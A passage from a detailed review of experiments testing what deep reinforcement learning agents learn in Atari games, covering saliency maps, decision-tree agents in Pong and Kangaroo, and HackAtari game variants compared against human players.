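The third claim came from the impression that enemies were more salient when they were close to the player, which might mean the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. The team first recorded 1,000 frames of normal play and compared each of the five enemies' saliency with its distance from the player. In the object-masking maps, the correlations had no consistent direction, ranging from −0.275 to 0.119 apart from one figure that looks like a misprint. The team then moved salient enemies closer or farther away at each step. The correlations now ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was distinguishable from zero.

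Atrey and colleagues also report no correlation for the blur maps, but their appendix gives correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for all five enemies in normal play, which is far too consistent to be chance. Nearer enemies were somewhat more salient in these maps. When the team moved the enemies, the correlation remained for only one of the five, at −0.126, so distance was mostly not the cause of the difference in salience.

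Watching and intervening plausibly give different results in Amidar because, as Foley and colleagues observed, its enemies move in fixed loops. An enemy's distance from the player is therefore correlated with the stage of the game, the score and the player's position, any of which could affect the saliency map. Moving only the enemy changes that distance while leaving the other three unchanged.

Even so, constant saliency would not prove that the agent ignores distance, because an enemy could matter equally at two distances and call for different moves. Foley and colleagues tested behaviour directly by giving the enemies new movement rules. When the enemies started close by and the agent could not jump over them, it died quickly under every rule except the familiar loops. This suggests that it had memorized the enemies' paths more than it had learned to avoid enemies, although some of the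 new rules, such as having enemies chase the player, also made the game harder.

### Similar maps from different networks

Atrey and colleagues treat a pattern that persists after the edit as stronger evidence that the agent has learned the concept. That inference depends on how closely the map reflects what the network has learned. Huber and colleagues tested this on DQN agents in four Atari games. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output layer, and compared the maps for 1,000 states per game.

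Randomizing the output layer changes which action the network prefers, so a faithful map should change a lot. The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little because their formula adds up the changes for all actions, so two networks can produce similar maps while choosing quite different actions. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change for the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the output layer. Most of the other methods they tested did not have this problem.

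An unchanged map is therefore only indirect evidence about the policy. The agent may play as before or, as in Amidar, much worse. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) still describes the lack of a known correct answer as the central obstacle to checking saliency maps of trained networks.

### Predicting which agents will fail

Saliency maps become more useful when researchers use them to predict behaviour and then measure that behaviour. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They added up the saliency of each object's pixels, averaged it over 50 frames and called the result an attention profile. They used the same 50 frames throughout training, so any change in the profile came from the network, not the images.

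In Breakout, the team trained ten agents with each of four methods: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a range of possible rewards. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in DQN and QR-DQN but only about 20% in A2C and PPO. QR-DQN scored about the same as A2C and PPO, around 400 points, so scores alone would not have shown this difference.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN lost nearly all their points, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which altered a similar number of pixels. This didn't hurt any agent's performance, so DQN and QR-DQN were not simply failing on any unfamiliar screen. As with the invisible wall, a loss this large means that they must also have been missing the ball.

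Part of the difference seems to come from the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN reuse in training. DQN agents with larger buffers focused more on the bricks and handled recoloured bricks less well. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN. Varying the buffer size within a method gives better evidence than comparing four methods that differ in many other ways, but the team trained only three agents for each buffer size.

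The result does not carry over to every DQN agent. In the experiments of Blüml and colleagues, DQN kept its score when all the bricks turned red. The bricks' shades may have differed between the experiments once the images were converted to grey, or the agents may have learned different policies. The new experiment shows that the bricks' appearance matters to some agents, but not what those agents use the bricks for. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that attention profiles alone can't establish whether the policy uses a feature.

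The researchers tested the agents' choices more directly in a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball earned or lost points. In the second, the agent also gained a point each time it hit the second ball and lost one each time it missed. They then gave 20 trained agents from each variant 100 trials in which the agents could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball that had received more attention, which was the first ball in the first variant and the second ball in the second variant.

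Agents from the first variant still paid some attention to the second ball and sometimes went for it, although it was worth nothing. Beylier and colleagues regard this as misplaced attention, but the agents may instead have used the second ball as a proxy cue for the first. Both balls started in the middle, moving in the same horizontal direction and opposite vertical directions, so at first the position of one revealed the position of the other. Removing the second ball and measuring how well the agent tracks the first would help settle this.

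### Hiding a cue during learning

The survey by Atrey and colleagues includes a claim by Zahavy and colleagues that DQN relies on the score pixels in Breakout. Zahavy and colleagues suggested training an agent that never sees those pixels. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar in twelve Atari games. They made saliency maps of a strong agent, the demonstrator, and chose areas that it used but that they judged a player could do without. They then trained new agents with those areas hidden.

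The new agents learned from the demonstrator's games, which creates a problem called confounding. In Pong, the demonstrator tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner. A learner that can't see the opponent will conclude that shots to the centre nearly always work. The team's method, Causal-DQN, corrects for this with pessimistic estimates. The less often the demonstrator chose an action in a given situation, the more weight the method gives to that action's worst possible outcome.

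The table shows average scores in five of the games after a million steps of training. Only the demonstrator saw the whole screen.

| Game | Main areas hidden | Demonstrator | DQN, learning from its own play | DQN, learning from the demonstrator | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Score, lives | 232.4 | 44.0 | 37.8 | 282.6 |
| Boxing | Score, time, right half of the ring | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
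| Chopper Command | Score, lives, radar | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | Score, the gopher's tunnel | 5,480.6 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Pong | Scores, opponent | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |

Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games. In Gopher, the player protects carrots from a burrowing gopher. The demonstrator tracked the gopher as it moved underground, but Causal-DQN did better by waiting near the centre and moving only when the gopher was digging its way out.

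Masking a cue during training can prevent a shortcut or show that a game is playable without that cue, but it can't detect a shortcut in an existing agent. In the lamp game from the first section, an agent that never sees the lamp has to learn to follow the target, and its score of 100 shows that the target is enough. That score doesn't show what an agent trained with the lamp in view follows. To find out, researchers have to change the lamp while keeping that agent's network fixed.

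Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator lost to Causal-DQN in some games because it relied on spurious features. They cite the saliency maps as evidence, but the hidden areas also contained information that a good player could use, such as the radar in Chopper Command, so attention to those areas need not be a fault. A direct test would be to run the demonstrator itself with misleading information there.

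An agent's failure to learn with a cue hidden is also hard to interpret. Plain DQN's low scores don't establish that it needed the hidden areas, because the comparison includes no DQN agent trained on the full screen for the same million steps. When the team trained DQN for longer on the masked games, its scores usually began to improve after about three million steps. In Boxing, a second demonstrator fought mostly in the hidden right half of the ring, and no agent learned anything useful from it. When the researchers hid the left half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100. The first failure was due to the choice of demonstrations, since the visible half contained almost nothing to learn from.

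The Amidar result complements the earlier experiment with the score. Causal-DQN outscored its demonstrator without ever seeing the score, so an agent can play at that level without it. The A2C agent of Atrey and colleagues saw the score throughout training and played worse when the displayed score was wrong.

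## Pong and Kangaroo: hypotheses read from decision trees and then tested

A decision tree over named objects shows which objects the agent compares, while a saliency map does not. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents whose policies are trees of this kind. One of them played Pong well by comparing the height of its paddle with that of its opponent's, and seemed to make little use of the ball. This gave the researchers a specific proxy cue to test, which most of the Breakout experiments lacked, and they altered the game to find out whether ordinary neural networks also rely on it.

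### From the screen to a decision tree

The agents go by the name SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. In a concept bottleneck, everything the agent takes from the screen has to pass through a set of quantities that people can read. SCoBots have two bottlenecks in a row, followed by the choice of an action:

screen → objects → relations → action

The first step lists the objects, giving each one's type, current and previous positions, size, colour and orientation. In most experiments, the team used OCAtari, a tool that reads the objects from the console's memory almost without error, instead of finding them in the pixels. The second step applies a fixed set of functions to the objects to obtain relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. The third step is a decision tree over these relations. In Skiing, for example, one path through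 the tree ends in a move to the right because the horizontal distance to a gate's left flag exceeds 15 pixels.

Decision trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning because a small shift in a threshold usually changes no decision. The team therefore first trained a small neural network on the relations, using PPO for 20 million frames, and then distilled it into a tree with VIPER (Bastani and colleagues, 2018). VIPER repeatedly runs the current tree in the game, records which action the network would have chosen in each state the tree reached, and fits a new tree to the enlarged set of examples. This teaches the tree to recover from its own mistakes, which a tree fitted only to the network's games might not learn. Because all of these states come from the unaltered game, VIPER can't separate two cues that always coincide there.

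The finished tree itself plays the game, so its rules are the agent's policy. The trees also performed well in Pong, averaging 17.2 points over three training runs, while PPO networks trained on screen images for equally long averaged 16.4.

### A rule about two paddles

In Pong, the agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left. A player who misses the ball gives the other a point, and the first to reach 21 wins. The reported score is the agent's points minus the computer's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. To return the ball, the agent has to move its paddle to the height where the ball arrives, so the ball is the intended cue for moving the paddle. The opponent's position matters only for deciding where to send the ball.

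Delfosse and colleagues printed the path the tree followed to its decision in one state of the game. The decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball was available in the same form, so the lack of a convenient ball measurement does not explain why the tree used the opponent's paddle.

One path covers only the states that lead down it, and other branches of the tree may well use the ball's position, so the researchers write that the agent is "largely ignoring" it. Still, the path was specific enough to suggest a change to the game and the expected result. If the opponent's paddle stops following the ball, the agent should stop returning the ball.

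### How closely the opponent follows the ball

Blüml and colleagues describe the computer opponent as moving its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. To measure how closely the opponent's paddle height tracks the ball's, the SCoBots team let an agent make random moves for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, was 99.6%. The rank correlations were 99.5% (Spearman) and 96.4% (Kendall).

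*Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) had reported a lower correlation, 0.84, over ten random games. The difference matters more than it may seem. If an agent estimates the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, its typical error is

σ √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation and σ is the standard deviation of the ball's height. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 156 pixels, so that σ is about 45. A correlation of 0.996 then leaves an error of about 4 pixels, while 0.84 leaves about 24. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall. An agent that saw only the opponent's paddle would return nearly every ball in the first case and miss most of them in the second. The gap between the two figures may come from how each team treated frames with no ball in play.

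Both figures are for random play, which differs from the play a trained agent sees. A random player rarely returns the ball and needs more than 2,000 steps on average to win a single point. A trained agent wins its points with steep shots from the edge of its paddle, and the two heights must differ each time the ball gets past the opponent. The correlation is therefore presumably lower in a trained agent's games. It may still be high while the ball is on its way back to the agent, which is when it matters most for the shortcut.

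The SCoBots team suggests that the agent came to prefer the paddle because the ball flickers on the Atari's screen and the paddle is more reliable. That would make sense for a network that takes pixels as input, but it is a less obvious explanation for the trees, which took the ball's position from OCAtari.

### Hiding the opponent and freezing it

The NoEnemy variant removes the opponent's paddle from view, though the opponent keeps playing. The SCoBots and PPO networks trained on normal Pong fell to the level of random play, and several DQN agents did about as badly. One DQN agent that had easily beaten the opponent could no longer return the ball.

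This result was almost certain for the tree, because a tree that branches on the distance to an object has no valid value to use when that object is missing. The result was new for the networks, but ambiguous, because a Pong screen with only one paddle is itself unfamiliar.

LazyEnemy is a better test because it separates the cues. The opponent's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent and moves again once the agent has hit the ball. The game stores the paddle's position in two bytes of the console's memory, and the HackAtari team found that only edits to byte 21 have an effect. While the ball is heading for the agent, the variant keeps writing the paddle's previous position back, so the paddle stays at the height where it last hit the ball. Both paddles and the ball look exactly as they did in training. Atrey and colleagues would call this a semantics-preserving intervention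 for the claim that an agent follows the ball.

Blüml and colleagues ran six kinds of agent on LazyEnemy. The table gives their scores in the same form as for Breakout. The last column shows the performance change, calculated from these rounded scores using the formula in the first section and the random score of −20.6 that the team measured in both games.

| Agent | Original Pong | LazyEnemy | Performance change |
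|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 (17 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −12) | −0.86 |
| C51 | 5 (4 to 6) | −13 (−15 to −8) | −0.70 |
| PPO | 18 (14 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −13) | −0.85 |
| i-DQN | 19 (19 to 20) | −18 (−19 to −17) | −0.93 |
| M-DQN | 20 (18 to 20) | −16 (−18 to −12) | −0.89 |
| IMPALA | 9 (7 to 11) | 6 (1 to 10) | −0.10 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. In the 2024 HackAtari experiments, scores fell similarly, from 16.0 to −12.6, for PPO agents trained for much less time.

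### Testing the other explanations

The agents must have been missing the ball, since that is the only way to lose a point in Pong, and a score of −15 corresponds to losing a game 21 to 6. If they had followed the ball correctly and used the opponent's paddle only to aim, as a good player does, they might have aimed badly but would not have lost points.

LazyEnemy is also no harder than normal Pong. The opponent starts moving late after each of the agent's shots, which should help the agent if anything. PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start averaged 18.1, slightly more than the 16.0 that others averaged in normal Pong. Blüml and colleagues also recruited human players, who scored −15.2 in normal Pong and −12.2 in LazyEnemy, a difference well within the uncertainty. These players were beginners and scored little better on LazyEnemy than the failing agents, so their results suggest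 only that the change does not make the game harder for someone who watches the ball.

NoEnemy needs its own control because removing the opponent might make the game unplayable. The SCoBots team trained new agents without the opponent in their list of objects. These agents averaged 17.5 in normal Pong and could also play NoEnemy. Information about the ball is therefore enough to play well, as Li and colleagues also found when they hid the opponent during training. But an agent that never receives the opponent's position has the same input in both games, so its performance could hardly have differed between them. Its success shows that NoEnemy is playable, but not that a network trained with two paddles should still play well when one disappears.

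In another experiment, the researchers left the opponent in view but gave the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. With this reward, agents early in training hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230, and the researchers report that the resulting agents did not rely on the opponent. So an agent can see the proxy cue throughout training without coming to depend on it, at least when it is also rewarded for following the ball.

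Generic brittleness is harder to rule out. LazyEnemy introduces no new shapes or colours, so those can't explain the result, but it does introduce a new combination, a ball far above or below a motionless opponent. A network could perform badly on such screens even if it had never used the opponent to find the ball. A neutral change, like the recoloured background in the lamp game, would help to show whether the agent relied on the opponent or fails on unfamiliar screens in general, but Blüml and colleagues ran only one variant of Pong. PPO's results with recoloured objects in Breakout were too mixed to predict how it would perform on an unfamiliar Pong screen.

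### Agents that kept returning the ball

IMPALA lost only about three points in LazyEnemy, and its confidence intervals for the two games overlap. An agent that found the ball by looking at the opponent could not have won in LazyEnemy, so the IMPALA agents must mostly have followed the ball. They had trained against the same opponent, with the same correlation between paddle and ball, so training on Pong does not always lead agents to rely on the shortcut.

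It is unclear why IMPALA avoided it. Blüml and colleagues suggest that collecting experience from many parallel games and updating the policy more smoothly may have helped, but they didn't vary these features one at a time. IMPALA's larger neural network might also have contributed. According to the paper's main text, the other agents used a smaller standard network, but according to an appendix, the PPO agents used one in the style of IMPALA's. If the appendix is right, the type of network can't be the whole reason.

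IMPALA scored only 9 in the original game, about half as much as most of the other agents, and the team had to evaluate it on a separate computer with different software. The different set-up might explain the low score. The variants probably still took effect on that set-up, because IMPALA dropped to zero there in the altered version of Kangaroo.

Two other groups of agents in the same study also did well in LazyEnemy. They were trained with PPO on images reduced to their objects, with the background blanked out. They scored 18 and 19 in normal Pong and about 12 in LazyEnemy, where PPO agents with the full image scored −15. The opponent's paddle was still in the image and still followed the ball during training, so these agents could have learned to rely on it. They trained for only 40 million frames, against 200 million for the others, so either the simpler image or the shorter training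 could explain the difference. A network might first learn to follow the ball and later come to rely on the opponent's paddle. Testing saved copies of one network from different stages of training on LazyEnemy would show whether this happens. Farebrother and colleagues tested copies of DQN in Freeway in this way.

An earlier experiment, by researchers outside the Technical University of Darmstadt group that produced SCoBots and HackAtari, supports the link to the opponent's movement. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes a custom version of Pong with two kinds of computer opponent. One always tracked the ball, and the other tracked it only while it was approaching, much as in LazyEnemy. Agents trained against the first opponent did no better than random moves against the second or against a human. The researchers suspected that the agents had used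 the opponent's paddle as an additional sign of where the ball was. Three years later, the SCoBots paper described the problem as previously unknown.

The basic agent struggled when trained directly against the partial tracker, and never got above 15 points in 10,000 training iterations. One would expect this if the constant tracker's paddle had been making the task easier. The PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy did not have this difficulty, so it may be specific to the small network in the 2021 study, which had a single hidden layer of 200 units.

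### Where does the agent's paddle go?

Under the shortcut hypothesis, freezing the opponent should lower the agent's score and, more specifically, make its paddle move to the frozen paddle's height. If the opponent stops at height 60 and the ball arrives at height 140, an agent that follows the opponent should wait near 60, one that follows the ball should be near 140, and one that weights both equally should be near 100. If the change has merely disrupted the network, the paddle's position should have no consistent relation to either height.

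The SCoBots and HackAtari papers report scores but not paddle positions, so they leave this prediction untested. Pong scores can't distinguish an agent that reliably goes to the wrong place from one that moves at random, because random play already loses almost every point. In the lamp game, an agent that followed a misleading lamp could be detected from its score, which was much worse than that of random play.

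The failing agents still did slightly better than random play, by about three to eight points. This fits the shortcut, because the frozen paddle is at the height where the ball set off. A ball on a nearly flat path arrives close to that height, so an agent waiting there would return it. But an agent that follows the ball badly would also return some shots.

The missing measurement would be easy to make, since OCAtari supplies the positions in every frame. For the moment at which each ball reaches the agent's side, a tester could fit the equation

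agent's height = a × ball's height + b × opponent's height + c

In normal Pong, the ball and the opponent are nearly always level, so many combinations of a and b fit almost equally well. In LazyEnemy, their heights differ, so the fit can separate their effects. A large b would be direct evidence of the shortcut. Comparing the PPO and IMPALA agents would show whether they use different cues or differ only in how well they handle an unusual screen.

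Until someone does this, the evidence is stronger for the SCoBots tree than for the networks. The tree's rule can be read directly, and it acts on the distance between the paddles. For the networks, the same shortcut is the best available explanation, but it is inferred from scores. This explanation correctly predicted the direction of the result in advance, and the main alternatives can't easily explain why agents start missing the ball when only the opponent's movement changes.

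### Why the saliency maps misled observers

Saliency maps of the PPO and DQN agents in normal Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles. To an observer, the agents seemed to be playing well, tracking the ball and their own paddle and trying to send the ball past the opponent. The SCoBots team took the collapse of the agents' performance in the variants as evidence against trusting such maps.

The maps did mark the opponent's paddle, but a good player and a player using the shortcut can produce the same map. For example, an agent might move level with the opponent's paddle, but only while the ball is approaching. Hiding either paddle changes the agent's move because it compares their heights. Hiding the ball also changes the move because the agent can no longer detect whether the ball is approaching. The map therefore highlights all three objects, although the agent never uses the ball's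 height.

The two players differ in the relation between the objects, which a map of important regions cannot show. Observers supplied a relation from their own knowledge of how to play Pong. The relation was explicit in the decision tree, which is why the tree led to a test and the maps did not.

### Kangaroo: a goal, not a cue

In Kangaroo, according to the game's manual, the mother kangaroo has to climb from the bottom floor to the top, where monkeys are holding her joey. The SCoBots tree suggested that the agent instead stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues calculate in the HackAtari paper that fighting the monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the manual's goal.

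The Pong agents had the right goal, winning points by returning the ball, but probably used the wrong information to reach it. The Kangaroo agents may have used exactly the right information, since an agent has to notice a monkey to punch it, and nothing suggests that they relied on a substitute cue. Their goal, however, was not the one the designers intended. Goal misgeneralization is not quite the right term for this, because it means pursuing something other than the rewarded goal, and the game does reward punching. The SCoBots team calls the problem an ill-defined reward.

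Blüml and colleagues tested the same six kinds of agent on NoDanger, the variant without monkeys or coconuts:

| Player | Original Kangaroo | NoDanger |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9,669 | 19 |
| C51 | 7,456 | 6 |
| PPO | 13,525 | 0 |
| IMPALA | 6,244 | 0 |
| i-DQN | 14,269 | 15 |
| M-DQN | 13,588 | 81 |
| Human players | 460 | 2,431 |
| Random play | 0 | 0 |

These drops are among the largest in the study, but they provide almost no evidence about cues, because the variant removes the monkeys that the agents had learned to punch for points. IMPALA's result fits this reading. It was the only agent in the Pong table that coped with a decoupled cue, yet its performance in Kangaroo fell as far as the others', because following the right cue doesn't help an agent that has lost its source of points.

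The HackAtari papers don't break the scores down by event, so we can't tell exactly how much of the drop came from losing the points for monkeys. The PPO agents scored zero even though they could still earn points from fruit and the joey. If they had regularly earned points from either in the original game and had kept behaving the same way, they would still have scored some points. So either nearly all of their original 13,525 points came from monkeys, or removing the monkeys also disrupted their movements.

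People scored about five times as much without the dangers as with them. The smaller human study in the 2024 HackAtari paper found a similar ratio, with scores rising from 2,344 to 12,200. But the comparison with the agents is uneven, because participants in the larger study read a description of their game, including its objective, before they started, while the agents had only the score to learn from. This difference matters particularly for Kangaroo, where the agents had learned from the score to fight.

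Two experiments suggest that the agents could pursue the joey but had never found the reward for doing so. The Safe and Close variant removes the dangers and starts the kangaroo on a random floor, sometimes near the top. Agents trained on it learned to reach the joey. PPO agents trained on NoDanger, where the kangaroo always starts at the bottom, scored zero, probably because of the long climb before the first reward.

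The SCoBots team instead changed the reward so that agents were rewarded for following the route to the joey, which meant moving up and moving left or right depending on the floor. These agents completed the level every time, while the ordinary SCoBots and the PPO networks never did. They also scored 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 for the ordinary SCoBots. Punching monkeys was therefore not the best policy that agents could find in 20 million frames of training, although the networks in the table above scored far more after 200 million frames.

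Rewriting a reward can introduce a new unintended goal, as the same team found in Skiing. When they rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next gate's flags, it learned to stop between the flags. It kept skiing only after they added a reward for speed.

Blüml and colleagues cite the Kangaroo result as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts. It shows that none of the agents could work out a new way to score when the old one vanished, although the human players did. But a test of cues in Kangaroo would have to start with an agent that already climbs to the joey and examine how it finds its way. Such an agent might look for the ladders, or it might have memorized how far to walk on each floor. Moving a ladder, which is possible in the JAXtari team's version, and observing the agent's path would show which it had learned.

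## Tests across many Atari games, with human players as a control

LazyEnemy and NoDanger belong to a much larger set of experiments, in which Blüml and colleagues tested networks on 32 variants of 17 Atari games and had people play one variant each of 15 games. They conclude that trained agents can't adapt when a game becomes simpler, and that these agents have learned shortcuts instead of the real objective. A fall in score can be enough to support the first conclusion, but the second also requires evidence of which cues the agent was using.

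### Why simplify a game?

Researchers who test robustness usually make a game harder, for instance by speeding up the traffic in Freeway. People struggle with such variants too, so an agent's lower score may only reflect the added difficulty. If the game becomes easier and the score still falls, difficulty can't be the reason. A Freeway player who watches for gaps between the cars should cross at least as often when the cars have stopped.

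This reasoning does not rule out other explanations for a drop in performance. It also assumes that changes that make a game easier for people also make it easier for a network's learned policy. For example, a policy might step forward whenever a car has just passed. Such a policy works well in moving traffic and responds to something a careful person would also notice. If the traffic stops, no car passes, so the agent waits at the kerb for the rest of the game.

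### Networks, games and scores

The six kinds of network were the same as in the Pong and Kangaroo tables. Blüml and colleagues trained the PPO agents themselves and took the others from collections published by other researchers. C51 was missing for some games. All the networks had trained only on the original games, nearly all for 200 million frames.

Each network played 30 episodes of every version, ten for each of three random seeds. At every step, there was a 25% chance that the emulator repeated the previous action instead of taking the agent's choice, and each game began with up to 30 idle steps. Both measures make it harder to succeed with a memorized sequence of moves. As in the Breakout table, the averages cover the middle half of the scores. The team calculated the 95% confidence intervals by resampling the results. With only three seeds, these intervals are a better guide to how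 scores vary from one game to the next than to how a newly trained network would do.

To average over games with very different scoring, researchers use the human-normalized score,

HNS = (S − R) / (H − R)

where S is the agent's score, R the score of random play and H the score of human players. Random play gets 0 and the human standard is 1. On the team's poster, the average human-normalized score fell by 0.5 for IMPALA and by between 1.0 and 1.4 for the other five networks. The losses of those five were therefore at least as large as the whole distance between random play and a human player.

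The result depends on which players the human score H comes from. PPO's 13,525 points in Kangaroo are 29 times the 460 points from the 2025 study, but only about six times the 2,344 points from the smaller 2024 study. The performance change from the first section avoids this problem because it compares an agent's score in the modified game with its own score in the original.

IMPALA's raw score fell by more than half in nine of the 15 games that people also played. The same happened to PPO in 11 games, to i-DQN and M-DQN in 12 each, and to DQN in 13. IMPALA also lost 85% of its score in James Bond, a game that is not in the poster's comparison with people.

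### Freeway with the traffic standing still

In Freeway, the player earns a point each time the chicken crosses the road, and a collision with a car sends it back towards the start. Blüml and colleagues write on their project page that agents fail at simple tasks such as crossing a road with no moving cars.

The published results have two easily confused rows for stationary traffic, "stop all cars edge" and "stop all cars". HackAtari's list of variants describes the first as stopping the cars at the side of the board. The second is presumably another variant on the list, in which the cars stop on the street and leave a tunnel for the player. The comparison with people used "stop all cars".

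| Agent | Original Freeway | Stop all cars edge | Stop all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 (16–33) | 6 (1–13) | 0 (0–0) |
| C51 | 32 (31–32) | 34 (22–40) | 0 (0–0) |
| PPO | 31 (30–31) | 39 (37–39) | 7.56 (0–20) |
| IMPALA | 33 (33–33) | 11 (6–19) | 35 (29–38) |
| i-DQN | 33 (33–33) | 0 (0–6) | 0 (0–1) |
| M-DQN | 34 (33–34) | 40 (39–40) | 0.38 (0–1) |

If random play scores 0 in both games, PPO's performance change in the last column is

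PC = [(7.56 − 0) − (31 − 0)] / |31 − 0| = −0.76

so PPO lost about three quarters of its score. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 20 points, which corresponds to a loss of anything from 35% to 100%. The same calculation for the "edge" row gives +0.26. Someone who mixed up the two rows would report a clear improvement as a collapse, or the other way round.

IMPALA scored 35 points in the second variant, which shows that the road was passable. The other networks failed to cross it even though it had become easier to cross. Stationary cars alone don't explain this failure. When the cars stood at the edge, PPO, C51 and M-DQN did at least as well as before, while IMPALA, which did well in the second variant, lost two thirds of its points. Only DQN and i-DQN failed in both variants.

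A colour change provides a rough control. When all the cars were black but moved normally, PPO's score fell from 31 to 25 and DQN's from 27 to 10. Most of DQN's trouble with stationary traffic might therefore come from a general sensitivity to how the cars look. PPO's score fell much more when the cars stopped than when they turned black, so their positions or movement probably affected it as well. Knowing where the chicken was would help explain the failures, because an agent that waits for cars to pass should stand still in front of a clear lane, whereas one that no longer recognizes the cars should walk into them.

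### Human players as a check on difficulty

Blüml and colleagues give the number of human participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another, which is eight or nine per game if each person played only one game. Each participant played several episodes of the original and of the variant. For each person and each version, the team again averaged the middle half of the scores. They then averaged the results across participants, so a very good player who completed many episodes counted no more than anyone else.

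Human players' scores rose clearly in 11 of the 15 games and by less in two. They fell slightly in BankHeist and further in Ms. Pac-Man. The results for 13 games therefore support the claim that the variant is no harder for a person. The study's main result is the contrast with the networks, which lost most of their points in many of the same games.

However, part of the human gain must come from practice. People have to learn the original game before the variant can serve as a zero-shot test, and beginners keep improving while they play. The 13 games include Amidar, Boxing and Breakout, whose variants changed only appearance. In Breakout the paddle and ball turned red, which hardly makes the game easier. If people still scored higher, they had probably just become better at Breakout, and they would have improved in the other games for the same reason. A second group that played the original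 game twice would show how large this effect is. The trained networks could not improve with practice, because their weights stayed fixed.

Beginners also have more room to improve. In Pong, people averaged −15.2 and random play −20.6, so a perfect 21 in the variant would have been a performance change of +670%. PPO started from 18 and could gain at most 8%. The gap between the human gains and the networks' losses therefore looks larger than it would if both groups had started at the same level. This is a reason not to read much into the size of the gap, though it doesn't explain why the networks lost points.

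Human players also bring prior knowledge to a game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), players took about two minutes to solve a game in its normal form and more than 20 minutes when the researchers altered it so that certain kinds of prior knowledge no longer helped. It especially helped players to know that objects are important and that things that look alike behave alike. Someone who sees stationary cars in Freeway already knows that a parked car won't run anyone over, but a network trained only on this game has had no way to learn that.

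None of this is a problem if the human scores are used only to check difficulty. It does weaken a comparison of intelligence, which the study's title suggests, because the people and the agents came to the variant with very different experience, and only the people had a written description of the goal.

### Four variants that change more than the difficulty

The poster divides the variants into those that strictly simplify the game and those that leave its difficulty unchanged. In four games, the score is hard to interpret in either way. The table shows how each network's average changed from the original game to the variant.

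| Game and variant | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, two police cars | 1,064 → 0 | – | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 1,291 → 0 | 1,319 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | – | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,667 → 328 | 3,961 → 1,412 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 123,623 → 0 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 6,336 → 1,134 | 18,170 → 1,392 |
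| Asterix, Obelix mode | 10,212 → 3,812 | 7,766 → 81,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 4,017 → 6,269 | 5,116 → 4,594 |

**BankHeist.** The player drives a getaway car through a maze-like city and robs banks, and each robbery brings out a police car. The variant replaces two of the banks with police cars, so there are more pursuers and fewer places to earn points. This doesn't make the game easier, and people did slightly worse, but they could still play it. All five networks tested scored zero. They had encountered police cars before, but never two of them before the first robbery. The networks may have been caught early, or they may have driven to places where a bank usually stands. Because the variant removes banks and adds police at the same time, the scores don't show which change caused the failure. Two variants with one change each would be needed to separate the effects.

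**Ms. Pac-Man.** The variant puts the player in a different maze. Human scores dropped even though practice should have raised them, which confirms that an unfamiliar maze is harder. PPO averaged between 326 and 357 points in each of the three mazes tested, about 5% of its usual score. This suggests that the network had learned routes through one maze more than a general way of finding pellets and avoiding ghosts. Annasamy and Sycara's agent also seemed to follow a learned route, since it ignored a pellet placed beside its usual path. A memorized route could be called a shortcut, with position in the maze as a proxy cue for where the pellets are. But a player who does look at the pellets also needs time to learn a new maze, so a lower score on this variant doesn't show which cue the agent used.

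In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that can torpedo sharks and enemy submarines, rescue divers and surface for oxygen. The variant removes the sharks and enemy submarines, and with them a major source of points, as NoDanger does in Kangaroo. C51's score fell from over 120,000 points to zero, presumably because it had earned nearly all of its points by shooting, which the game rewards. DQN, i-DQN and M-DQN still scored some points, probably by rescuing divers.

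In the original game, PPO's confidence interval runs only from 1,826 to 1,840 points and IMPALA's from 945 to 958, while M-DQN's spans almost 6,000 points. Such consistent scores would fit agents that never surface and shoot until the air runs out, much like the Seaquest agent that Rupprecht and colleagues saw suffocate. The original game is enough to show that such an agent has not learned to manage its oxygen. In the variant, stray projectiles can still destroy the submarine, according to the notes to HackAtari.

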